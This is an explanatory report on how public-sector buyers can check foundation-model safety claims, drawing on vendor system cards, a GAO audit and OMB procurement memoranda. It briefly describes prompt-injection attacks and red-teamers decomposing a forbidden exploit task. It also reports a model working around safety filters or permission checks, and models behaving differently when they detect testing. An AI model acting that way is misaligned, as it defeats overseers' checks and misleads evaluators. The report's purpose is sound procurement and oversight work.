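# How public-sector buyers can verify the safety claims of foundation models they procure

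## What vendors claim and how governments buy models

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that companies can use to build many products. Government agencies use such models to review documents, draft letters, write software and answer residents' questions. Very few agencies could train their own, so they buy them. The seller may be the developer that trained the model, a vendor that only sells it, or an integrator that builds it into a working system. Sometimes one firm trains, sells and integrates the model.

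Vendors' safety claims describe what a model will not do, cannot do or is protected against. A buyer can hardly check these claims the way it would check a vehicle against a specification, because the same model can answer one phrasing of a question well and another badly, its developer may replace it within months, and much of the evidence is internal to the developer. How much a public buyer can verify depends mostly on the kind of claim and on how much access to the model the purchase provides.

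### Five kinds of claim

Developers publish most of their safety claims in system cards, where they report how they trained and tested a model and what risks they found. Google DeepMind lists its equivalents in *Model cards*. The claims in these documents fall into five kinds.

Claims about accuracy and reliability are usually comparative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested both models on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, and counted how often the new answer contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually error-prone, so the results do not give an error rate for ordinary use. A buyer can use them to compare the two models on hard cases, but not to estimate how often a model would make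 mistakes in routine work such as writing letters.

A second kind of claim concerns refusal of harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests with harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model's responses did not help with the harm 94.67% of the time through the API (the channel by which other software sends requests to a model) and 99.53% of the time on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. Agencies also care about how often a model refuses harmless requests, since a health department does not want an assistant that declines to discuss addiction. On harmless but sensitive prompts, the model refused 0% of the time through the API and 0.34% on claude.ai.

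A model can also be attacked when its user means no harm. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model will process. Anthropic's example is an email with hidden text telling an assistant to forward a month of internal messages. The testing firm Gray Swan maintains a benchmark of such attacks, and Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra on what appears to be nearly the same set of attacks, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' numbers are not quite comparable, because Anthropic tested a configuration in which filters sent some requests to an older model, while OpenAI tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint."

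Claims about limits on dangerous capabilities describe what a model cannot do, even for a determined user. Anthropic judges that the model behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. OpenAI, by contrast, states that Astra's hacking capability has reached the level its own policy labels Critical. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists weapons information, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation as the areas where the company looks for severe risk.

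The last kind of claim covers the company's processes for training, security and monitoring. Buyers cannot confirm these claims by prompting the model. OpenAI states that it encrypts saved copies of Astra and monitors the model's internal use of tools with a system that alerts staff who can stop the work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company publishes with redactions, covers similar topics, including the security of model weights (the trained parameters).

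In a heading on its *Claude for government* page, Anthropic promises that the product is "Safe to deploy and fast to approve". It supports this claim with an authorization at the High level of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing the security of cloud services. Further down the page, Anthropic explains that FedRAMP certifies cloud services and that AI models are "software components, not cloud services". The authorization is evidence about the environment in which the model runs, but not about whether the model's answers are correct or which requests it refuses.

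### How developers test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models or versions. The rule can matter as much as the tasks. Anthropic measured factual accuracy with AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics that the model must answer without looking anything up. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and a question the model declines counts as zero. A model that gets 60% right and 3% wrong scores 0.57, and so does one that gets 75% right and 18% wrong. Anthropic's model scored 0.57, about level with its predecessor, but it declined fewer questions and got more right and more wrong. An agency that tells people about filing deadlines may well prefer a model that declines more often.

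Benchmarks also become less useful once models score near the maximum, because the test no longer separates them. Developers call such a test saturated. A worse problem is test contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions or close copies of them, so its score partly measures memory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects an earlier statement that Anthropic had trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. It had also trained on the public test questions. Anthropic replaced the chart of public-test scores with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used in training.

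A public buyer can check a vendor's safety claims with a held-out test, whose questions the vendor has never seen. Vendors use a weaker version themselves. For example, OpenAI took half the prompts in one set of attack tests from an automated attacker that it had kept out of Astra's training. That is useful evidence that the defences work on unfamiliar attacks, but OpenAI still chose the attacker and marked the results. A buyer that writes its own questions and keeps them secret has a stronger test, at least the first time, because sending the questions to the vendor's servers may expose them.

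Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, using people or programs. The result depends heavily on effort and method. According to Anthropic, a contractor called Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. It never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, the testers split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, and in four of them got a working exploit with the help of a second, weaker model. If red-teamers find no weakness, they have shown only that any weakness was hard to find with the time and methods they used.

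### Five kinds of evidence

A buyer can rank its evidence by how much it depends on the vendor. From most to least dependent, the kinds of evidence are the vendor's assurances, the vendor's documents, an outside evaluator's report, the buyer's own test, and monitoring of the model in use.

Vendors' claims can be wrong even when no one is acting in bad faith. Carahsoft's *Anthropic Solutions for the Public Sector*, a reseller's page, advertises Claude for Government with authorizations up to FedRAMP High and IL5, a US Defense Department security level. Anthropic says the product is not an IL5 environment and directs buyers who need that level to Amazon's cloud. The reseller's page may be out of date, or it may confuse two ways of buying Claude. Either way, a buyer who relied on it could put data in an environment not authorized for it.

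Vendors' safety claims are more often selective than wrong. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the company's best results to date on an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and better resistance to prompt injection than the previous Opus. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated the same day, adds that when tested as a coding and computer-use agent without production safeguards, it had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models compared. Both accounts can be accurate, but a buyer who reads only the announcement won't learn about this weakness.

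Documents are better than announcements because they contain methods and numbers that others can question. But the vendor decides what goes in them and runs most of the tests, as Anthropic says of its own card. The vendor also decides when to publish. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing safety documentation, and Fortune reported that one governance expert found the six-page card that followed "meager". Google denied breaking its commitments and promised a fuller technical report with the final version. Vendors may also revise documents after publication, so buyers would do well to keep dated copies. OpenAI published its Astra card on September 3, 2026 and on September 22 corrected the health scores, which had come from a misconfigured test. A health ministry that copied the scores into a bid evaluation between those dates would have had the wrong ones.

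An outside evaluator reduces this dependence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Claude Opus 5.5 before release under an unpaid agreement. It had API access for 10 business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, but did not set out to verify compliance with Anthropic's own risk thresholds or assess the model's alignment. An agency that saw only "tested by METR" in a bid could easily assume the examination was broader than it was.

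The buyer's own test is the first evidence that concerns the buyer's own work, including its forms, languages and residents' questions. Its main weakness is its small size, which makes rare failures easy to miss. Anthropic monitored its internal use of the model behind Fable 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a failure occurs on average once in 10,000 runs, and runs are independent, an agency that tries 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). It would need roughly 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

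Monitoring a model in use can cover more cases than a test can, and the cases are real. But it starts after the purchase, and a failure may affect some residents before the agency notices it. The monitoring is independent of the vendor only if the agency holds the logs and its staff check a sample of the model's answers for accuracy.

Since a vendor can assert anything, the table starts with documents.

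| Claim | Vendor's documents | Outside evaluator | Buyer's own test | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | General scores only | Yes | Yes, on the agency's own cases | Yes, if staff check answers |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Yes, for the tested set-up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resistance to attack | Yes, for known attacks | Yes | Partly; needs skilled attackers | Partly; misses undetected attacks |
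| Limits on dangerous capabilities | Main source | Yes, with deep access | Rarely | Very little |
| Company process | Main source | Only with access inside the company | No | No |

### The model and the system built on it

Residents and staff always use a model as part of a system, which also includes standing instructions (the system prompt), documents that the software retrieves, filters that block or reroute requests, and tools such as email or a database. A change to any of these can change the behaviour that a safety claim describes.

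In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, the claude.ai system prompt alone cut the rate of harmful responses from 5.33% to 0.47%, about elevenfold. Both tests used the same model, with the further safeguards Anthropic uses in production switched off. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share that the model handled appropriately rose from 60% to 94% with the prompt, though the margins of error were wide. On election topics, the prompt brought no improvement (90% against 88%, within the margin of error). An agency that builds a service on the API starts from the results without that prompt, and Anthropic encourages such developers to add safeguards of their own.

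Instructions that make one model much safer may do little for another. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces and measured how often they caused unintended harm, with and without a policy telling them when to ask for the user's approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. An agency that switches models would have to retest its instructions to know how well they work on the new one.

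Filters can change which model answers. In the Gray Swan tests of Fable 5.1, Anthropic's filters switched roughly half of the coding runs, and 23% of runs overall, to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Attacks succeeded about as often with or without the switch, but Anthropic found in a separate audit that it made behaviour slightly worse on several measures. Filters also distinguish products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on the same model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos.

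Tools and documents add their own risks. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer screen, and in none when it called software tools directly. Retrieved documents can lead the model to a wrong or outdated answer it would not have given without them, or to a correct one it did not know. A closed-book benchmark such as AA-Omniscience measures neither effect. Testing the model is still useful, because a weak model makes every system built on it harder to secure, but it cannot replace testing the finished service.

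### Buying routes and what they let a buyer see

Governments buy models by five main routes, which differ in how many of these layers the buyer can inspect or change.

In a direct purchase, the agency signs with the developer. According to *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government*, Anthropic is the contracting and billing party for Claude for Government and offers security teams a summary of its penetration tests under a confidentiality agreement. The product is a finished desktop application that runs in a secure environment owned by Palantir, a software company. Agencies can also order through Carahsoft, which mainly changes the paperwork. The buyer can test exactly what its staff will use, and its administrators choose which models each person may access. But the government edition gets new models shortly after their commercial release and lacks some commercial features, so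 a trial of the commercial edition is an imperfect guide to how the government edition will behave.

Buying a model through a cloud provider gives an agency more technical control, because it can send test prompts in bulk, write its own instructions for the model and record the results. The agency also takes on the work of adding safeguards, and its contract may be with the cloud provider, which may know little about how the developer trained the model. Anthropic's own API has no FedRAMP authorization, so US agencies that need one reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. FedScoop reported in 2025 that AI companies commonly partner with cloud providers that already have FedRAMP authorization.

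An agency that buys through an integrator gets a working system, such as a benefits assistant, which it can test from the outside. The contract determines whether the agency can also see the instructions, the filters, the logs or even the name of the model. If the system fails, the integrator and the developer may blame each other.

A model is even harder to examine when it is built into another product. Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted organizations, but the same model powers Claude Security, a code-scanning product open to every customer on its Enterprise plan. These customers can judge the scanner's findings but cannot prompt the model directly. An update may also add an AI feature to software that an agency bought years earlier, with no new purchase to prompt a review.

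Open-weight models give the buyer the most freedom. The agency can run the weights (the model's trained parameters) on its own machines, test them as often as it likes without showing the vendor its questions, and stay on one identified version, known as version pinning, without negotiating for it. But it must supply the filters, security and monitoring that a hosted service would include. The agency also cannot tell from the weights alone what data the developer trained on or how carefully the developer tested the model.

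Some governments buy versions of models that are not available to the public. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) quotes Anthropic's head of public sector describing the Claude Gov models as "custom-built for our national security customers". A system card for the commercial model is evidence about a related product, so the agency needs either separate documents for its own version or tests it can run in a classified environment.

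## What auditors found in government AI purchases

An agency with enough access to test a model may still not test it properly because it lacks staff or time, or because its contract does not require the vendor to cooperate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, found examples of each problem in its audit of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026). Officials told GAO that they had trouble choosing tests and finding experts, and some had contracts that did not let them hold a vendor to a standard. None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned.

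### How GAO did the study

GAO worked on the audit from October 2024 to April 2026, at the request of two senators. It picked four purchases from the Department of Defense, four from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), three from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and two from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies. Its auditors read programme documents and 44 contracts and agreements that these four agencies awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials involved. They also interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce, mainly about the work of its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so some findings cover five agencies and others four.

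GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety. They include commercial products and custom systems, several types of contract, and projects at every stage from early development to retirement. GAO found candidates in public inventories of AI uses, in news stories and, for the Defense Department, in a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. It calls the sample "nongeneralizable", meaning the cases show what can go wrong but not how often across the government.

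The phrase "all five agencies", which recurs in the findings, should be read with some care because the unanimity comes partly from GAO's method. GAO started with difficulties raised by officials at most of the agencies, grouped the most common into six areas, and only then confirmed that every agency faced them. Its description of the method also mentions no interviews with vendors, so its explanations of why a contract went badly come from the buyers.

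The largest limitation for a buyer of foundation models is that GAO describes only four of the 13 purchases as generative AI. These are a planning tool at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA, part of DHS), an Air Force chatbot called NIPRGPT, a GSA chatbot for building maintenance, and USAi, a GSA platform that offers agencies several companies' models. Most of the others do narrower work, such as matching faces at airports or detecting seizures. A buyer can test a face-matching system by counting right and wrong matches. Chatbots are harder to test because users will ask questions that nobody listed in the contract, and people may disagree about whether an answer is wrong. GAO's findings about contracts, staff and record-keeping probably apply fairly well to foundation models, since buyers need all three for any purchase, but its few observations about accuracy apply less well.

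The newest contract in the sample is from February 2025, two months before the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued M-25-22, its guidance on buying AI. The 13 cases therefore cannot show whether that guidance works.

GAO looked less closely at the large deals of 2025. In July, the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. It used "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from federal purchasing rules. Companies that rarely sell to the government may prefer these agreements because they worry about their intellectual property, slow awards or special accounting requirements. GAO had earlier found that the agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency. They don't always include the protections that are standard in ordinary contracts, so officials have to decide which ones to add. An agency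 could use that freedom to negotiate strong testing rights, but it may well have none if its negotiators forget to ask for them.

### Choosing tests and finding people to run them

Officials at all five agencies told GAO that they struggled to determine how to test AI, both before and after awarding a contract. Agencies would naturally look to NIST for tests, but NIST officials said that well-defined, universal ones do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. Agencies can still test models for their own uses. A benefits office, for example, can check whether a model summarises its claim files correctly, but it has to design the check itself, which takes people who understand both the claims and the technology.

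People with technical expertise were scarce at every agency. At VA, officials working on Automated Decision Support, a system that helps assess veterans' benefits claims, said they lacked the expertise to set good criteria for choosing a vendor. An agency needs such criteria before it tests anything, because otherwise it cannot say which results would count against a bidder. At the DHS agency responsible for cybersecurity, officials relied on experts to oversee the vendor of a system that flags unusual network activity, but had trouble getting access to data scientists and cybersecurity specialists, which they said caused delays.

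Testing once is also not enough. A model's reliability can decline over time, which GAO calls model drift, and officials at several agencies said they needed to test continuously. Most of the contracts GAO reviewed were for services, in which the vendor continues to supply AI capabilities. Officials who manage some of the most sophisticated systems in the sample said the quality of a vendor's service affects results more than the quality of its algorithms. If they are right, an agency that tests only the model before signing does not evaluate the more important part of its purchase, the vendor's service.

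Slow purchasing makes early tests less useful. Senior VA leaders said that a contract under the ordinary federal rules can take two years to award, including up to a year for approvals. A developer may replace its model more than once in that time, so a model the agency tested at the start could no longer be for sale. The agency would need to test again shortly before it signs, and few procurement schedules allow time for that.

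Vendors sometimes offer AI that an agency did not ask for. When GSA bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment, for example, the vendor offered a chatbot as an extra. GAO acknowledges that accepting such offers is often a quick way to get new technology, but warns that an agency that does so without adding AI terms to the contract runs a greater risk of unexpected costs and model drift. Such an agency also has no written standard to test the AI against.

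Cost was another difficulty at all five agencies. The Army rejected one proposal for targeting software in its XM-30 combat vehicles that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. Officials on another Army programme said that buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the computing infrastructure needed to keep it running. GAO does not report what any of the agencies spent on testing, though agencies have little other information to help them decide how much to verify.

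### FEMA's planning tool

FEMA's purchase of a planning tool, one of the four generative AI purchases, is the clearest case of a buyer without testing rights. The tool, Planning Assistance for Resilient Communities, used generative AI to help communities draft parts of their hazard mitigation plans, which set out how a place will reduce the damage from floods, fires and other disasters.

FEMA officials concluded that they would miss key deadlines if they awarded a new contract for their specific needs, so they used an existing one. DHS placed the order through GSA's Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of preapproved vendors with established prices. This was faster, but it limited the AI terms that FEMA could include. The officials told GAO that they therefore could not require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the tool's planning features.

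FEMA's planners could presumably have tested the tool themselves by comparing its drafts with plans that people had written and noting what it left out or got wrong. But FEMA had no way to make the vendor test the tool and improve it in response. This matters even for an agency with good testers, because the vendor can change the system and the agency usually cannot. By February 2026 FEMA had stopped using the tool. GAO gives no reason, so the retirement should not be taken as evidence that the tool performed badly or that the missing tests caused it to fail.

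FEMA's choice may have been reasonable, since a slower contract with better terms might have delivered the tool after communities needed it. But the case shows that an agency can give up testing rights when it chooses a purchasing route, before anyone has looked at a model.

More agencies may soon face this choice because OMB directed agencies in July 2025 to consolidate purchasing through GSA. Consolidation should make buying faster and prices lower, but it also makes the wording of GSA's shared contracts more important. A small agency with no AI lawyers gets testing rights automatically if the shared contract includes them, but if they are left out, every agency that orders through it may have the same problem FEMA had.

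### Maven's early and later contracts

Maven, a Defense programme run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, analyses imagery to identify potential military targets for people to assess. It uses machine learning and computer vision, and GAO does not list it as generative AI. Other buyers can learn from it because its officials changed their approach over several rounds of contracts.

According to the officials, Defense initially funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. The programme developed its software in short cycles, with weekly deliverables. Because the contracts lacked clear requirements, officials found they could not hold vendors accountable for those deliverables. They told GAO they are now adding metrics and requirements for model performance before awarding follow-on contracts.

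A performance requirement specifies what the vendor must build and gives the agency grounds to refuse a delivery that falls short or demand a correction. Without one, a tester may find that a model misses too many targets, but the agency has no contractual standard to point to, and the vendor can reasonably reply that it never promised a particular rate.

Maven's officials also reported awarding relatively small contracts to several vendors to test their products before committing to larger purchases. A small trial has advantages over a vendor's demonstration because the agency can give each vendor the same task and material, and can reject a weak product before building its operations around it. Vendors also have a reason to cooperate, since a larger contract may follow.

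Small trials have limits for a buyer of foundation models, however. The vendor may supply a different version by the time the large contract starts. Trials with several vendors also take money and staff time. Maven could draw on computer scientists, software engineers, cybersecurity experts and testing specialists, whereas a small agency might have none of these. GAO reports no accuracy figures from before and after the change, so the evidence that the newer approach works better comes from the judgement of the officials who adopted it.

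Testing rights can also depend on data rights. Maven held a two-day meeting of lawyers, contracting staff and programme staff to work out which rights to data and intellectual property it needed, and officials said afterwards that they still wanted more training. FEMA awarded a contract for a different tool, which used aerial images to assess damage to buildings, without obtaining certain data rights. As a result, it could not share the model's outputs with other federal agencies and with states, which might have been able to compare them with what they saw on the ground.

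### Lessons that nobody wrote down

VA tried the SoKat Suicidal Ideation Engine, which scanned veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts to alert crisis responders. VA retired it in January 2023, before it went into production. Officials had determined that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost.

The purchase was a success in one respect, because VA compared the product with what it already had and stopped before it depended on the system for veterans in crisis. Many buyers never make that comparison. But the officials told GAO that they did not document the lessons, although VA has several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. Those teams would have benefited from knowing how VA tested SoKat, what VA compared it with, and which signs of distress the system missed or wrongly flagged. Without a record, the next team may have to pay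 to learn the same things again.

The same gap affected FEMA's damage-assessment tool while it was in use. FEMA officials found that the model had trouble distinguishing between types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate on images from regions unlike those in its training data. They gave the vendor suggestions for improving accuracy but did not document them. FEMA then chose to continue with the vendor for another 12 months. GAO pointed out that other FEMA staff using the same contract around the country might not learn what their colleagues knew about the system's reliability. In February 2026, DHS officials reported that FEMA had retired this tool as well.

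Only a user is likely to discover that a model confuses types of dwelling in a particular area. When officials don't record such an error, the government loses information that a vendor is unlikely to provide.

### Four recommendations and the agencies' replies

GAO reviewed the AI policies of Defense, DHS, GSA and VA and found that none required officials to record lessons from AI purchases consistently, although some described the practice as worthwhile. Officials at the four agencies said they had not done so because the policies did not require it. They also said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own and would like contract terms that other agencies had already vetted.

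GAO's one recommendation to each agency, in nearly identical words, was to change its policies so that officials systematically collect lessons from AI purchases, including good contract clauses, and submit them to a shared online repository that GSA manages. All four agencies agreed, but some committed to more than others in their letters, which GAO printed with the audit.

| Agency | What it told GAO | Target date |
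|---|---|---|
| Defense | Agrees, with no plan described | None given |
| DHS | Will add a section on collecting lessons to its AI procurement guide | July 31, 2026 |
| GSA | Agrees and "has a plan to address it" | None given |
| VA | Will set out what officials must upload to the repository and when | August 1, 2026 |

VA's reply is the most useful of the four because VA promised rules on content and timing. Without such rules, a requirement to "share lessons" could produce a repository full of general advice. In mid-July 2026, GAO still listed all four recommendations as open, meaning it had not confirmed any action. The DHS and VA dates were still about two weeks away, so the open status does not show that either department was late.

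The recommendations are modest. An agency could comply with them fully without ever testing a model, as long as it recorded whatever it did learn. GAO reasons that OMB's guidance already covers testing and contract terms, and that agencies now need to follow it and learn from each other. That seems sensible, but a repository will not supply the data scientists whom officials said they lacked. An agency with no testing rights in its current contract will also not gain them by reading about another agency's clause, so the benefit would come mostly at the next purchase.

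### The same gaps in the United Kingdom

A year before GAO's audit, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, reached similar conclusions about staff and lessons. Its report, *Use of AI in Government* (2025), draws on a hearing with officials, written submissions, and a survey of 87 government bodies by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor. The survey covers far more bodies than GAO's 13 cases, but the committee did not trace individual contracts as GAO did.

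Of the bodies surveyed, 37% had deployed AI and 70% were piloting or planning it. The committee found no systematic way to gather and share lessons from these pilots, which closely matches GAO's finding. The committee also found a shortage of skills. In the survey, 70% of bodies said difficulty recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills was a barrier, and about half of the civil service's advertised digital and data roles went unfilled in 2024. Technical architects, who design computer systems, earned about £30,000 a year less in government than in the private sector.

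The committee put more emphasis than GAO on public transparency. By January 2025 the government had published only 33 records under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, through which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. On purchasing, the committee reported concerns that a few large companies dominate the market and that buyers may become locked in to one vendor. It said much less about the problem FEMA had, where a contract gave the buyer no power to require tests, so the UK report neither confirms nor contradicts GAO on that point.

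The government accepted every recommendation. It promised in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025) to have a structured process for collecting and sharing lessons from pilots by May 2026, and a public framework for buying AI by January 2026. It also reported that officials who approve digital spending now check whether AI projects comply with the transparency standard. This should produce more records, but even complete records can include untested vendor claims.

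Some of these dates have slipped. The science and technology department reported its progress in a letter to the committee in May 2026. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), an outside summary of that letter, gives September 2026 as the new date for the purchasing framework. The department cited reorganisation and the time needed to put resources in place. It also pointed to an existing purchasing system that gives public bodies access to 598 AI suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized. Having more suppliers may help competition, but it also means more claims to check.

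The shortage of people will take longer to fix. In another letter to the committee, the department's most senior official, Emran Mian, set out a plan to raise digital, data and cyber staff from about 5% of the civil service to 10% by 2030. Mian (2026) acknowledged that the government lacks clear forecasts of its demand for AI skills, so it is hard to say whether even doubling that share would give departments enough people to test the models they buy.

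## What US agencies must ask vendors to disclose

The White House budget office, OMB, has issued two memoranda on what federal agencies should ask of AI vendors. M-25-22, from April 2025, covers most kinds of AI and deals mainly with testing and contract terms. M-26-04, from December 2025, covers large language models (LLMs), the foundation models that produce text, and deals mainly with the documents to request from vendors. Together they give agencies fairly strong grounds to run their own tests, but much weaker grounds to demand evidence about security or dangerous capabilities.

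### Testing and contract terms under M-25-22

OMB's M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts that an agency renews or extends after that date. It does not apply to the intelligence agencies, national security systems, or common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. An agency that gets a foundation model through its ordinary office software may therefore have none of the rights below.

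OMB makes some steps compulsory, though often with a qualifier such as "practicable", and only encourages others.

| Subject | What agencies must do | What OMB only encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before award | Test the systems that vendors propose, "to the greatest extent practicable" | Demonstrations in conditions close to real use; a test environment on government networks |
| Monitoring after award | Secure a contractual right to evaluate the system regularly | Making the vendor monitor the system and correct unacceptable behaviour |
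| The vendor's own tests | Have the contract describe them, with no ban on sharing the methods or results internally | Seeking documents that help the agency track performance |
| New versions | Nothing specific | Performance standards before release, a return to the old version if the new one falls short, and notice of new features |

The most useful rule for a buyer of foundation models is that an agency running an independent evaluation must use data it has defined itself. OMB adds that the vendor should not have access to these data, and that they should be as similar as possible to what the system will handle in use. A benefits office, for example, would test on letters with the misspellings and missing pages that its staff see.

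The rule is harder to follow when the model runs on the vendor's servers, because every test question passes through them. A test environment on government systems would solve this if the vendor agreed to install its model there. OMB also wants contracts to permanently bar vendors from using an agency's non-public inputs and outputs to train commercial models without the agency's consent. Under such a term, a vendor could still see the questions but could not legally tune its next model to them.

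Vendors must give agencies the access and time to complete an evaluation. However, OMB lets an agency leave the testing to the vendor "when most appropriate", without explaining when that is. The agency must then monitor the work closely and require results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce, if practicable. GAO found technical experts scarce at every agency it audited, so many agencies will probably leave the testing to vendors.

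These terms would have given FEMA the power it lacked over its planning tool, but it is unclear how soon they will apply to a buyer in FEMA's position. FEMA placed an order under an existing GSA contract. M-25-22 refers to contracts and to options that extend them but, unlike M-26-04, does not mention orders.

OMB requires more for high-impact uses, where AI output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The purchasing agency must tell vendors what documentation it will need, and the contract must ensure compliance with the risk practices in a companion memorandum, M-25-21.

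The weakest part of M-25-22 for foundation models is probably its treatment of new versions. OMB lets agencies decide whether to set performance standards for a new version and whether to require a return to the old one. GSA has since written its own AI contract language, which took effect on October 19, 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

### The documents that M-26-04 requires

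OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) carries out President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order sets two principles for LLMs the government buys. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

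OMB turned these principles into a duty to collect information. An agency must obtain enough from the vendor to determine whether the model complies, but nothing in M-26-04 requires the agency to test the model itself. In every solicitation for an LLM, the agency must request at least:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which often summarises training, risks, safeguards and benchmark scores (OMB notes that few vendors produce all three cards)
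- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be as simple as a general inbox.

An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, and OMB suggests that models serving the public may be such a case. The agency can ask about training choices that affect factual accuracy, standing instructions for handling disputed questions, and the types of output that filters restrict. It can also ask about any training done outside the United States and any changes made to comply with foreign regulation. It can request the vendor's bias tests and their methods, and benchmark scores that compare ambiguous questions with straightforward ones. Finally, it can ask about enterprise controls, such as tools for comparing models or features that make a model cite its sources.

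The last item in the fuller set is changes by third parties. A vendor that did not develop the model would disclose any filters, instructions or extra training it has added. This is especially valuable to an agency that buys through an integrator, because those additions may make the product behave quite differently from the model described in the developer's card.

OMB tells agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. The label supports termination for default only if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

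### Deadlines and what agencies have done

Agencies must include these requirements in every solicitation or order issued after December 11, 2025. They should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before using an option to extend one. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and create a process for staff to report violations. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

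The Pentagon issued detailed guidance on AI procurement on October 20, 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). It includes a template memorandum for choosing which disclosures a purchase needs, solicitation wording that tells vendors what to submit, and wording for the contract itself. Department components can adapt all three to the risk of a purchase. The guidance came seven months after OMB's deadline, though the department may have updated its general policies earlier. The templates should help contracting staff, since officials told GAO they wanted vetted terms instead of having to write their own.

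In the legal publication Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memorandum's text supports both criticisms. The bias results that an agency can request come from the vendor's own tests. And if an agency finds it impracticable to modify a long contract, the contract can continue unchanged until its next option, which may fall after the memorandum has lapsed.

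### Which safety claims the documents cover

The table matches M-26-04's documents to the five kinds of safety claim. "If reported" means the card may contain the evidence, but OMB does not specifically ask for it.

| Claim | Use policy | Card | User resources | Feedback channel | Fuller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | No | General scores | Advice on proper use | Errors that users notice | Scores on ambiguous questions; source citation |
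| Refusal of harmful requests | Names forbidden uses | If reported | Little | Very little | Types of output that filters restrict |
| Resistance to attack | No | If reported | Sometimes, in developer guides | No | No |
| Limits on dangerous capabilities | Names forbidden uses | If reported | No | No | No |
| Company process | No | Summary of training | No | No | Training steps; red-teaming for bias |

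The policy is about truthfulness, so it covers accuracy best. But a vendor could meet the request for benchmark scores with numbers that have little to do with the agency's work. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning. Neither score measures how often the model would misstate a benefits office's eligibility rules.

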